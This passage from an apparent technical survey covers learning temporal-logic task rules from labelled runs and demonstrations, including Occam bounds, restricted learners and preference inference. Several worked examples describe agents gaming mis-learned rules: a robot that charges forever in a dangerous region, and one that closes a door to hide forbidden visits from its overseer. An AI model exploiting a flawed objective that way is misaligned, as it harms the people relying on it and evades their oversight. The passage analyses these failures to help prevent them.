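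Neider and Gavran's second learner arranges small formulas in a decision tree. It can handle hundreds of examples but doesn't guarantee a minimal formula. Each path that ends in "accept" is a conjunction, and the complete formula joins these paths with "or", so a tree with many accepting paths can memorise good runs in the same way.

An exact learner avoids this problem whenever a short formula fits. The short formula can still be wrong.

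### A robot that must not get stuck

Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, of which R is dangerous. A log contains one good run (A, B, B, …) and one bad run (B, R, R, …), in which the robot enters R and never leaves. The developer wants to prevent the robot from getting stuck in R, but a learner might return A ∧ X G B, which requires the robot to start in A and then stay in B forever.

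At least four formulas with very different meanings separate these two runs:

| Formula | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | the robot starts in A | 1 |
| G ¬R | the robot never enters R | 3 |
| G F ¬R | the robot never gets stuck in R | 4 |
| A ∧ X G B | the robot starts in A, then stays in B | 5 |

The only formulas of size 1 are A, B and R. B is true of the bad run and R is false of the good run, so A is the unique minimal formula that separates the runs. Every exact learner must return A, which is also wrong here. With the usual operators, three formulas of size 2 and twenty of size 3 separate the runs too, so 24 separating formulas are smaller than the intended one.

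Well-chosen additional runs can solve the problem. Each row of this table adds runs to those in the rows above. Equivalent formulas count as one.

| Runs added | Smallest separating formulas |
|---|---|
| good: A, B, B, …; bad: B, R, R, … | A |
| good: B, A, A, …; bad: A, R, R, … | G ¬R and X ¬R |
| good: B, R, B, B, … | several of size 4, including G F ¬R and X X ¬R |
| good: R, B, R, B, …; bad: A, B, B, R, R, … | G F ¬R |

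Seven runs are enough to make the intended rule the shortest formula that fits them. But each added run rules out particular wrong formulas, and an ordinary log might not contain the right runs. The learner needs a good run that passes through R, which a careful operator would avoid producing because R is dangerous.

The intention is not entirely clear. Zhang and colleagues call R an area the robot should avoid, which suggests G ¬R, but the rule they describe as ideal only prevents the robot from getting stuck there. Asking the developer to label the run B, R, B, B, … would settle which rule they meant.

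### Optimising the wrong rule

A developer who reads formula A will probably notice the mistake. The danger is greater if a program optimises behaviour to satisfy the formula before anyone reads it. Suppose an agent controlling the robot receives a reward of 1 if its run satisfies the learned formula, plus a small bonus for every step it spends charging, and the only charger is in R.

The formula A depends only on the first step. If the robot starts in A, it has satisfied the formula before it moves, so its best plan is to drive to R and charge there forever. The run A, R, R, … satisfies the learned rule but is exactly what the developer wanted to prevent. If the robot starts in B, it cannot satisfy the formula, so only the charging bonus affects its behaviour and it again ends up in R.

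The rules G ¬R and A ∧ X G B are too strict. Under either one, the robot stays out of R but can never charge. Someone would probably discover this quickly, because the robot would stop working.

Even the intended rule, G F ¬R, permits bad behaviour. A robot can satisfy it by leaving the dangerous area R for only one step in every thousand. The developer presumably also wants visits to R to be short, but neither the rule nor the two logged runs indicate this.

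The formula A classifies both logged runs correctly, but neither run starts in A and ends in R. High accuracy on recorded runs is therefore weak evidence that a rule is safe to optimise. The agent produces new runs, and training favours those that earn the most reward, including any that the learned rule wrongly accepts.

This is a worked example, not an experimental result. Zhang and colleagues and Fahim and colleagues compare formulas but do not train agents to satisfy them. The closest experiment is the lava example by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which used a numerical reward instead of a formula.

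### When every run starts the same way

Zhang and colleagues give another example in which the shortest formula describes an accidental feature of the sample. Two processes share a resource that only one of them may use at a time, a rule called mutual exclusion. Each process raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, uses the resource and lowers its flag. An analyst records which line of the program each process has reached and wants to infer the rule from these traces.

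Given one correct run, the exact learner Flie can return a1₀, which means that process 0 is at its first line when the run starts. This is true but gives no information about the shared resource. More correct runs don't help, because they all start on that line. Similarly, "the robot starts at the charging station" is true of all good runs of a household robot that always starts there.

A run that violates mutual exclusion and starts on the same line would rule out a1₀. But the program never lets both processes use the resource at once, so its log cannot contain such a run, and the analyst would have to invent one.

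### Restricting the form of the formula

Zhang and colleagues' learner, Atlas, instead lets the analyst restrict the formula. Requiring it to begin with G is not enough, because Atlas could return G F a1₀. The analyst also has to forbid temporal operators after the G and ask for as many mentions as possible of cs₀ and cs₁, which are true when process 0 or process 1 is using the resource. Atlas then returns

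G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁),

which is mutual exclusion.

The same program also has a defect that lets both processes wait for each other forever. Given a bad run where this happens, a learner restricted to formulas of the form G(φ → F ψ) might return G(a3₀ → F a1₀), which requires process 0 to eventually return to its first line whenever it has been waiting. The analyst would prefer G(a3₀ → F cs₀), which requires it to eventually get the resource. Both formulas have size 6, so choosing the shorter formula doesn't settle which to return. Atlas finds the one the analyst wants if the analyst requires ψ to come later in the program than φ.

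Atlas translates the traces, the meaning of the operators and the analyst's restrictions into a MaxSAT problem, in which some conditions are mandatory and others are preferences with different priorities. If small size is given a low priority, it only decides between formulas that do equally well on all higher-priority preferences.

An analyst who asks for an invariant about cs₀ and cs₁ already knows most of the answer, so the mutual exclusion example may make the method look more useful than it is. A more natural use is to extend an existing rule. One robot arm has the rule F green ∧ G ¬red, which requires it to reach a green region and avoid a red one. Its designer now also wants it to visit a blue region and supplies new good and bad runs. If these runs differ only in whether the arm reaches blue, the size-2 formula F blue separates them, and an exact learner could drop the old conditions.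 Atlas can instead keep as much of the old rule as possible and return F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue.

Zhang and colleagues supplied one or more expected formulas for each problem and counted it as solved if a program found any of them within 180 seconds. This is closer to a test of recovering the intended formula than the benchmark for Bolt, where any separating formula counts.

| Task | Problems | Atlas | Flie | LTLSketcher |
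|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes sharing a resource | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Extending a robot's rule | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakening a rule that is too strict | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |
| Total | 138 | 113 | 35 | 13 |

The comparison mainly shows the value of the additional information. Flie received no restrictions and had to list separating formulas until it reached an expected one. LTLSketcher received the closest template it could represent, had only one attempt, and could not express many of the restrictions. Atlas had no such advantage on 485 problems without restrictions, and it was at least as fast as Flie on 417 of them, including those where both ran out of time.

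The voting machine example also shows why listing several formulas can help. In the bad run, a voter leaves before confirming the vote, and a corrupt official enters the booth and changes it. Atlas found two rules of size 5 that exclude this run. One allows a candidate to be selected only while the voter is in the booth, and the other keeps officials out once the voter has entered a password. An analyst who sees both can adopt either or combine them.

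### Comparing learned rules with the originals

Fahim and colleagues generated traces from known formulas, corrupted some of the recorded facts, and compared the formulas that three learners returned. The first learner was a version of Flie that tolerates misclassified traces, and the second was the same program with a requirement to mention certain propositions. The third was their own learner, which considers how the recorded traces might be wrong. The table shows some results for the two versions of Flie.

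| Original formula | Flie | Flie with required propositions |
|---|---|---|
| G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac) | X hot | ac → G occupied |
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | ¬x₁ | x₁ → G x₀ |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | x₁ | (x₀ → x₁) U x₁ |
| F x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |

The three learners returned 30 formulas in ten settings, and none is equivalent to the original. The first original formula requires the air conditioning to be on at the step after a room is hot and occupied. In three of the four settings based on this formula, Fahim and colleagues' own learner returned G(ac → occupied), which permits air conditioning only in an occupied room. A controller could satisfy that formula by never switching the air conditioning on.

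The problem is probably less severe for clean data than in these results. The researchers corrupted the traces and allowed the learners to misclassify between 14% and 25% of them, which makes very short formulas easier to accept. They also tested only a few formulas.

A learner can also classify most traces correctly with a formula that misses the temporal structure. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) used 1,000 traces per target formula. On one target, an exact learner timed out, while a MaxSAT learner limited to small formulas returned the single proposition b, which classified 91% of the traces correctly. Like A in the robot example, b depends only on the first step, so an agent optimising it would have no incentive to behave well afterwards.

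Explanations in words may help. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) combined traces with English descriptions of 17 formulas. Giving a language model the traces as well as the description improved its formula in 10 cases and made no difference to its quality in 3. The evaluation was partly based on hand-graded similarity to the original formulas, which is less reliable than testing equivalence. The researchers also started from formulas, so their descriptions may be more precise than an ordinary user's.

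### Whether a finite sample can determine a formula

ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ask when a finite sample can leave no ambiguity at all. A sample uniquely characterises a formula within a fragment if every formula in the fragment that separates the sample is equivalent to it. Any learner that searches only this fragment and fits the sample must then return the right rule.

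For finite traces and at least two propositions, very few fragments have such a sample for every formula. No fragment with "until" does, and neither does any fragment that contains a temporal operator and both ∧ and ∨. Even the fragment with F and ∧ is too expressive.

The rule F(locked ∧ off) requires the door to be locked and the light to be off at the same moment, at some point in the run. A competing formula requires the door to be locked, then the light to be off, then the door to be locked, and so on for a thousand alternations, where "then" means at the same step or later. A single moment at which both facts hold satisfies the chain, so the chain is true of every good run. In a bad run the two facts never hold together, so satisfying the chain would take at least a thousand steps. Shorter bad runs therefore cannot distinguish the two formulas, and for any finite sample that the intended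 rule fits, a long enough chain also fits.

The household rule is ambiguous in a similar way if the learner may use full LTL. Suppose the longest trace in the sample has 1,000 steps. The rule "obey the household rule, or put the cup away at step 1,001" has the same truth value as the household rule on every trace. But it has size 1,011, so a learner that prefers small formulas would never return it. The difference also doesn't matter if the robot always finishes within 1,000 steps. Formula A is a more serious problem because it is short and disagrees with the intended rule on ordinary runs.

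One fragment that does allow unique characterisation is useful for ordered chores. It contains X, ∧ and a strict "eventually", which is true if something happens after the present step. It can express the rule that the robot washes the cup at some later step and stores it at a step after that. If every proposition is true throughout a three-step trace, this rule is true, but any formula with more than two nested temporal operators is false because the trace is too short. Labelling that trace as good therefore leaves only finitely many different formulas, and one further trace for each wrong formula is enough to rule them all out.

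This result has practical limits because nobody could demonstrate the three-step trace, which requires the robot to wash the cup, store it and be in the nursery at the same time. The fragment also cannot express that the robot must stay out of the nursery.

ten Cate and colleagues also consider patterns that each stand for many finite traces. Two patterns determine the rule about the door and the light, even in full LTL. The good pattern is "any steps, then one where the door is locked and the light is off, then any steps", and the bad one is "any number of steps, none with both". Patterns can determine every formula built from strict "eventually", ∧ and ∨, but someone who can label such a pattern has nearly stated the rule already.

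Their proof for this larger fragment first constructs samples with infinitely long traces and then turns these into patterns. For a formula of size m, the total size of the infinite-trace sample is at most doubly exponential in m (m appears in an exponent of an exponent), though many formulas may need far smaller samples. But they cite a result by Fortin and colleagues that no polynomial bound is possible for strict "eventually" with ∧ over finite traces.

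The situation improves if the sample only has to work for one particular learner. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that some learner has a suitable finite sample for every LTL formula over finite traces. Given this sample, the learner returns the right formula, and adding more correctly labelled traces doesn't change its answer. Their proof uses Gold's 1967 method, in which the learner goes through a fixed list of formulas and returns the first that fits. The sample must rule out every earlier formula that isn't equivalent to the right one, though one trace can rule out many.

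An exact learner with a fixed tie-breaking rule can learn from finitely many traces because it prefers short formulas, but the same preference makes it return formula A until someone adds a trace that refutes it.

### Asking about the traces that matter

Roy and Huang built a learner that generates traces to distinguish between candidate formulas. It starts with ten labelled traces and lists all formulas up to a chosen size and nesting depth that fit them. It then computes a trace on which the smallest formula and another candidate disagree, and the user labels it. Each label eliminates at least one formula, and the process ends when no trace can distinguish the smallest remaining formula from the other candidates.

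With a simulated user, this method found an equivalent formula for all 36 targets. Beyond the first ten labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when it could request a label for any trace, and 2.5 more in simulated environments such as an office or a taxi service. The search considered up to 5.1 million candidates. For short rules, a few well-chosen questions can therefore remove most of the ambiguity that ten random traces leave.

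The test favoured the learner in several ways. The targets with unrestricted traces used three propositions and had size at most 7 by Roy and Huang's count. The learner's size limit was always one more than the target's size, whereas a real user would not know the right limit. If the intended rule is larger than the limit, the guarantee no longer applies. The simulated user never gave a wrong label.

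The learner can ask for a hint about what kind of mistake a run contains, such as a missing event or a wrong order. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. A wrong hint does no lasting harm if the learner uses hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, but if it uses them to exclude formulas, it may never consider the intended one. The restrictions in Atlas carry the same risk, because the intended rule is excluded if an analyst requires a form it doesn't have.

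In the simulated environments, the learner asked only about runs that could happen there, so its rule had to agree with the target rule only on those runs. If the nursery door is always shut while the robot is learning, no possible run enters the nursery. The household rule is then equivalent to the same rule without G ¬nursery, and none of the learner's questions can distinguish them, but the two rules differ once the door is opened.

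## Learning theory: whether the shortest rule is the right target

The shortest separating formula is often wrong when there are few traces. A classic result in learning theory gives a reason to trust it more as the number of traces grows. But that reason applies just as well to many longer formulas, and it depends on assumptions that human teaching often violates.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner chooses its rule from a finite class H that was fixed before any traces were seen. The traces are drawn independently from some distribution, and the intended rule labels each one. The error of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the intended rule on a new trace from the same distribution.

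Call a rule bad if its error is above some tolerance ε. A bad rule fits one random trace with probability below 1 − ε, and it fits m independent traces with probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many traces, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits the sample has error at most ε. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of the 1994 textbook by Kearns and Vazirani, contains this proof. A learner with such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

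The number of traces needed for the guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of formulas, so it stays manageable even when there are many formulas. If all 126 million formulas of size up to 10 over five letters had an error of 10%, about 650,000 of them would still fit 50 random traces by chance. After 217 traces, the expected number would be about 0.015.

The looser count from the enumeration bound, 40^k formulas of size up to k, is easier to use for longer formulas. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 399 traces for size 10 and 1,137 for size 30, compared with 217 and about 650 from the exact counts. Either way, tripling the size of the rule roughly triples the number of traces needed. The fast algorithm for X and ∧, which returns a formula at most three times the minimal size, is therefore nearly as good for this purpose as an exact learner.

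These figures assume a size limit chosen in advance. A learner that tries sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on can divide the permitted failure probability among them, for example by allowing δ/(k(k + 1)) for size k. At size 10, this adds 47 traces.

### How far from minimal a rule can be

*Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) showed that a fast method for finding a "nearly minimum" hypothesis consistent with any observations is also a fast PAC learner. The hypothesis can be much longer than the minimum. In the version by Kearns and Vazirani, its length may be as large as the target's length raised to any fixed power, and may also grow with the number of examples m, but no faster than m^β for some β below 1.

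They apply this to conjunctions of simple conditions. Their learner keeps only the conditions true of every positive example, then builds its rule by repeatedly adding the one that rejects the most remaining negative examples. If r conditions would be enough, the learner uses at most about r ln m conditions.

The same method works for rules made of short temporal parts, such as the complete rule for the cup, which has six parts of size at most 5. There are 17,706 formulas within that size limit over its six propositions. A learner that found the smallest number of parts would need 617 traces for the guarantee above, while the fast method might return 52 parts instead of six and would need about 5,100 traces. That is a lot of labelling, but the fast method avoids the NP-hard step and still predicts new labels well.

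The hardness of approximating the shortest formula therefore matters less for prediction than it first appears. Even for chains of subgoals, a formula within a logarithmic factor of the shortest length would predict well enough, though no known fast algorithm is guaranteed to find one.

A partial converse also holds. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthens a 1990 theorem by Board and Pitt about classes in which one can add a list of exceptions to any rule. If such a class has a PAC learner, it also has one that returns hypotheses of limited length. Full LTL over finite traces allows exceptions, because a formula can describe any single trace exactly. Learning therefore implies some compression, but much less than finding the shortest formula would require.

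### Why the bound does not favour short rules

The proof uses the number of rules in H, not the size of any formula, so short formulas have an advantage only because there are few of them.

Suppose a designer writes down 10,000 complete household rules, each of size 60, before seeing any traces. A learner that finds a fitting rule on this list needs only about 122 traces for the same guarantee, fewer than for formulas of size up to 10. Learning a chain of ten subgoals takes 191 traces with five letters and 560 with 200 letters, although each chain has size 29. How hard it is to search the 10^23 chains over 200 letters is a separate question. The guarantee would hold even for a list of random formulas of size 1,000, if one of them happened to fit.

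An Occam-style guarantee applies only if the learner finds a rule that fits the person's judgements, and a learner restricted to short formulas will find one only if a short formula describes those judgements. Whether one does is a question about people, so the evidence has to come from surveys of the rules they hold. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), a notebook entry last updated in 2025, criticises the common idea that such guarantees explain or prove Occam's razor.

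A designer who has better information than a rule's size can use it in the same framework. The designer gives every rule a weight before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/w) for a rule of weight w. The weights can favor short formulas, or they can favor rules that people often have, so that common rules can be learned from few examples however long they are.

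### One rule in two vocabularies

Which rule is shortest also depends on the language. Suppose one robot's perception system reports *store* (the robot is putting the cup away) and *clean* (the cup is clean), while another's reports *stow* (the robot is putting a clean cup away) and *hide* (the robot is putting a dirty cup away). Both robots can express the following two rules, but the rule that is shorter for one is longer for the other.

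| Rule | First vocabulary | Size | Second vocabulary | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never put the cup away | G ¬store | 3 | G ¬(stow ∨ hide) | 5 |
| Never put it away dirty | G(store → clean) | 5 | G ¬hide | 3 |

Suppose both robots use exact learners and are given the same two runs. In the good run, the robot leaves a dirty cup alone for two steps. In the bad run, it waits for one step and then puts the dirty cup away. With the first vocabulary, every minimal formula is something like G ¬store, which also rejects a run where the robot waits for a step and then puts away a clean cup. With the second, every minimal formula is something like G ¬hide, which accepts that run.

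Replacing each *store* with *stow ∨ hide* adds two symbols. At most about half the symbols in a formula are propositions, so a formula of size k grows to at most 2k + 1, and the amount of data the Occam bound requires roughly doubles at worst. However, a completely different rule can become the shortest, and with few traces the choice of shortest rule determines how the robot behaves.

The choice of operators matters in the same way. Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020) point out in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* that LTL cannot express that something happens at every n-th step, while PSL, an industrial standard, does so easily. Most people would call "water the plant every other day" a simple rule. For a month of 30 daily steps, an LTL formula of size 57 can list the fifteen watering days, but no LTL formula works for every length of time.

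### Traces that are not random draws

People rarely teach by random sampling. Someone who shows a robot 400 runs may be repeating 20 different runs 20 times each. The sample then contains at most 20 independent draws, and the bound gives no guarantee for formulas of size up to 10. A learner that picks informative questions, however, may need far fewer labels than the bound suggests. Its guarantee must then have another basis, such as having eliminated every rival formula.

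Labels can be wrong too. Sakakibara's *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* notes that the original results depend strongly on perfect examples, and extends the approach to noisy ones. If no rule in H fits perfectly, a standard alternative is to choose the rule with the fewest mistakes and require its error to be within ε of the best possible. The number of traces needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For size 10 and the same ε and δ, a simple version of the calculation gives about 8,100 traces instead of 399.

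A more serious problem arises when a robot acts on the learned rule, because the bound covers only runs like those in the sample. Suppose only one example run in 10,000 enters the nursery. A learned rule that omits G ¬nursery but is otherwise correct has an error of at most 0.0001, far below the tolerance of 0.1. But if the quickest route to the cupboard goes through the nursery, a robot optimising this rule will violate the true rule on every run.

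The guarantee can extend to a robot whose behaviour stays close to the examples. If no run becomes more than C times as likely as it was among the examples, an error of ε can grow to at most Cε. In the nursery example, C is at least 10,000, so keeping the final error below 0.1 would require an initial error below 0.00001, and about 4 million traces for formulas of size 10. No finite C works if the robot can produce runs that never occur among the examples, as the robot that learned formula A did when it drove into region R to charge.

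### Good runs only

Demonstrations usually show only what to do. For example, people don't break cups to teach a household robot to avoid breaking them. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) observe in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that collecting negative examples can be unrealistic when it would mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians.

If the examples include only good runs, the shortest rule that fits them is "true", which accepts everything. The Occam bound does not prevent this, because the error is then measured only on good runs, all of which "true" accepts. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), a short overview of two methods, concludes that a learner in this setting must also require the rule to be specific to the examples.

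The most specific rule has the opposite problem, because it accepts only the given runs. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues therefore combine specificity with a size limit n, an idea that Avellaneda and Petrenko had used for automata. The learner must return a formula that has size at most n, is true of every good run, and is as specific as possible, meaning that no other formula that meets the first two conditions accepts a strict subset of the runs it accepts.

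The original household sample has two good runs, ({wash}, {store}) and (∅, {wash}, ∅, {store}). With a size limit of n = 3, two of the tightest formulas are G ¬nursery and G F store, which requires the robot to be putting the cup away at the last step. Neither implies the other, so the learner may return either. A larger limit lets the formula capture more detail, but also more coincidences in the sample. Whoever sets n is therefore deciding how strict the rule will be, and the good runs don't determine which n is right.

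The first of their two algorithms for LTL starts with the formula "true" and uses a solver to search for another formula within the size limit that accepts all the good runs and rejects some run that the current formula accepts. If the new formula is tighter, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the algorithm generates a bad run that rules out the new formula, and searches again. A full guarantee would require the solver to consider distinguishing runs of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, or 2^2048 for n = 10. In the experiments, the researchers limited these runs to 8 steps, so the guarantee does not apply.

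The tests covered 12 common software patterns, with 10,000 good runs per pattern and a formula size limit of 10. The first algorithm returned a formula at least as specific as the original in five cases, and a slower algorithm did so in three. Some of the original formulas were larger than the limit. A more specific formula is not necessarily a success, because it may forbid acceptable runs.

On recordings from a simulated drone, the algorithms found rules such as "a change in yaw is always accompanied by a change in roll". This usefully describes how the drone flies, but it may not be a requirement. A tight rule learned from a person's demonstrations has the same ambiguity. If the person always washed the cup with the left hand, the tightest rule might require using the left hand even if the task does not.

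More good runs do not remove the problem in general. In 1967, Gold proved that no learner can identify every rule in a class from good runs alone if the class has a rule for each finite set of runs and a rule that accepts all runs. LTL over finite traces is such a class. If a learner can eventually identify every finite set, we can show it one run until it guesses that only this run is acceptable, then add a second until it guesses those two, and so on through all possible runs. The learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on "true", the formula that accepts every run, even if that is the intended rule.

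### Preferences and planning errors

The discussion so far assumes that labels or demonstrations reflect what the person wants, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that favoring simple explanations cannot separate these mistakes from the person's preferences.

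They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which expresses what the person wants, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a choice of action for every situation. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to work out both parts. For someone who always washes a cup before putting it away, at least four pairs fit:

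| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| chooses well | values clean cups in the cupboard |
| always chooses the worst option | hates clean cups in the cupboard |
| follows a fixed habit whatever the reward | zero for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing whatever π prescribes |

More observation cannot distinguish the four pairs, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any reward function fits that behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. An assistant that picks the wrong pair can do great harm. With the second pair, for example, it would try to help the person by keeping the cups dirty.

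Preferring simpler pairs does little to exclude the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Given any pair that fits, a program can compute the policy π by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines then produce the habit pair in the third row or the greedy pair in the fourth. Both are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The second row negates both the planner and the reward in the first. If −p is the planner that does for R what p does for −R, then (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R) and has nearly the same complexity. Counting computation time as well as program length does not change the conclusion much.

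The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these conversions are short. Complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. This raises the vocabulary problem again, because one could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest description.

The theorems show that strange pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is much more complex. As evidence, they note that describing human biases takes a great deal of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for extracting preferences from behaviour.

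One reply is that the intended pair could be complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. People may behave as they do because they have certain goals and pursue them imperfectly. The habit pair would then be slightly longer, because it has to contain the whole policy. The theorems don't exclude this. But the difference might be only a few symbols, and it is hard to see why so few symbols should count so heavily against the pair with two minus signs.

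Another reply is that the argument would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and strange divisions are possible there too, such as a law that simply lists every event. The comparison is fair for prediction, since all the pairs in the table predict equally well. But an assistant should also promote the reward and correct for the planner's mistakes, so it needs the division itself to be right.

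People can also say what they want, but this framework treats speech as more behaviour, so the observer still needs an assumption about when people mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this is hopeless. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they presumably share assumptions of this kind, and a designer could build some of them into a learner.

### How far this reaches task rules

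Learning a chore from labelled runs already relies on one such assumption, that "good" means the run satisfies the person's rule. Without it, the person's rule with an honest labeller fits the data exactly as well as the negated rule with a labeller who reverses every answer. The assumption is safe because anyone who can use the buttons will press the right one most of the time.

Systematic oversights are a more realistic problem. Suppose the person labels runs by watching them, and misses visits to the nursery when the door is closed. Let *open* mean that the nursery door is open. Two explanations fit all the labels:

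- The rule is G ¬nursery, and the person overlooks visits behind a closed door.
- The rule is G ¬(nursery ∧ open), and the person labels every run correctly.

An exact learner that treats every label as correct must reject the first rule, since some runs labelled "good" violate it. It returns the second rule or a shorter one that also fits the labels, and a robot that optimises the second rule will learn to close the door behind it. More labels from the same person only add evidence for the wrong rule. Allowing for a few random mistakes does not help if closed-door visits are common, because the mistakes are not random. They depend on what the person can see, so the learner must be given that information.

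Any regularity in demonstrations could be either a requirement or a habit. For example, a person who always wipes the counter before storing the cup may require that order or may just be used to it. Bayesian learners make an explicit assumption about how rules produce demonstrations, so a designer can at least inspect and change it.

The result is less of a problem for learning chores than for learning human values in general. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any reward function, while a designer can restrict a household robot's learner to a fairly small set of plausible rules. For most of these rules, it is reasonable to assume the person's answers are accurate. This assumption fails mainly when the person cannot see or does not understand what the robot did, which is likely to happen more often on long tasks.

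### What minimality is still good for

Minimal size is still a reasonable criterion, because a rule that someone has to check before a robot follows it should be short. The 52-part conjunction predicts well but would be hard to check.

A stated criterion also makes errors easier to diagnose. When an exact learner returns A for the robot that must not get stuck, the developer knows it did so because no smaller formula fits the traces. With a heuristic learner, the same output might depend on the order of the search. If adding one trace to an exact learner's input raises the minimal size from 9 to 30, the developer has good reason to check that trace's label or ask whether the vocabulary lacks a proposition. The same jump is less reliable evidence with a heuristic learner, because the search might just have missed a smaller formula.

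Finally, a short formula is unlikely to fit many labels just by memorising them. Picking one of the 126 million formulas of size up to 10 takes about 27 bits, so one that reproduces 400 labels has compressed 400 bits into 27 and probably reflects a real pattern. A formula of size 30 that reproduces them also compresses them well, since it takes about 89 bits. The formula X(¬nursery U store) fits the four household traces but doesn't compress their labels, because picking one of the 4,452 formulas of size up to 5 over three propositions takes about 12 bits and the labels take only four.

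## Experiments with people: demonstrations, and how people understand rules

People who teach a robot a chore usually show it a few good runs and no bad ones. When all the examples are good, the smallest formula that fits them accepts every possible run, so a learning program needs a criterion other than size to choose a rule. Several researchers have found such criteria in the way people carry out tasks. Others have tested whether people can read a formula well enough to notice when it is wrong.

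### Setting a dinner table

Shah and colleagues recorded 71 runs in which six people set a dinner table while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. The intended rule has 12 conditions. One protects the centrepiece, and eight require a particular piece, such as the fork or the mug, to reach its place if the meal calls for it. The other three require the large plate to be placed before the small plate, and both plates before the bowl. In LTL, the rule has size 74, which is far too large to find by plain enumeration.

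The learner starts with the possible conditions and only selects which to include, so it does not have to search all formulas of that size. It multiplies each rule's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed runs if that rule is the intended one. The best candidate is the rule with the highest product.

Shah and colleagues tried three priors, which allow different kinds of order between subtasks:

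- **Single chain:** all subtasks follow one sequence.
- **Separate chains:** the subtasks form several sequences, with no required order between one sequence and another.
- **Trees:** each subtask comes before everything below it in its tree, but different branches can go in any order.

For the dinner table, the separate chains allow about 200 million rules and the trees about 2.4 billion. All three priors include each avoidance or completion condition with probability 0.8, so they don't favour short rules.

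The likelihood favours strict rules even more strongly. If a run satisfies a rule with N conditions, its likelihood is proportional to 2^N, because only one of the 2^N combinations of true and false conditions satisfies the rule, and a run is unlikely to satisfy a long list by accident. One extra condition doubles the likelihood of each run that meets it, so ten such runs favour the stricter rule by a factor of 1,024. When the likelihood ignored the number of conditions, the learner gave more weight to simple, uninformative formulas.

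In simulated tasks, an agent had to visit four or five locations and avoid five threats. When three of the five locations had a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true rule among the five most probable candidates. When all four locations had a fixed order, the learner eventually recovered the exact rule with the separate-chains prior but still failed after 30 demonstrations with the tree prior.

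In the dinner-table task, the separate-chains prior always put the true rule among the top five. With the tree prior and all 71 runs, the best candidate also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People had followed this order in 67 of the 71 runs, presumably out of habit. Shah and colleagues say they set the penalty for a violation to cancel the evidence from four good runs. With that penalty, the four exceptions should have ruled out the extra condition. Their sampling method may have missed the better rule, or their program may have used a weaker penalty.

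### What 90% similarity means

Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% between the inferred and true rules, both in simulation and at the dinner table. They calculate similarity by dividing the number of conditions the two rules share by the number that appear in either. The rule with the extra fork condition therefore has a similarity of 12/13, or 92%.

A rule that omitted only the centrepiece condition would also score 92%, because it would share 11 of 12 conditions, but a robot following it could knock the centrepiece over. The measure weights every condition equally, so a harmless addition and a dangerous omission can get the same score. Shah and colleagues also report the best similarity among the five most probable rules, which helps a user only if someone can pick out the right one.

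Shah and colleagues argue that extra orderings restrict the robot without causing incorrect behaviour. This is usually true, but an extra ordering can prevent the robot from finishing. For example, if the fork is missing, a robot that must place it first can never put down the spoon.

The learner can also infer a requirement from a coincidence, even when its examples include bad runs. Shah and colleagues gave it 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had labelled for three objectives. For the objective of losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft, the learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because this often happened in successful missions. The learner still predicted the expert's labels on unseen exercises better than neural networks did. Its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were between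 0.67 and 0.88, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the networks.

### Explaining the demonstrator's choices

A rule can be true of a run without explaining why the person acted that way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, score each rule by how well it predicts the demonstrator's choices. They imagine an agent that satisfies the rule as often as the demonstrator did but otherwise acts as randomly as possible, given what it has seen so far. The rule's likelihood is the probability that this agent would produce the observed runs.

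To calculate the agent's choices, the method works backwards from the end of the run. A finished run has value θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, Q(a) is the expected value of the situation after action a, and the agent takes that action with probability

e^Q(a) / Σ_b e^Q(b).

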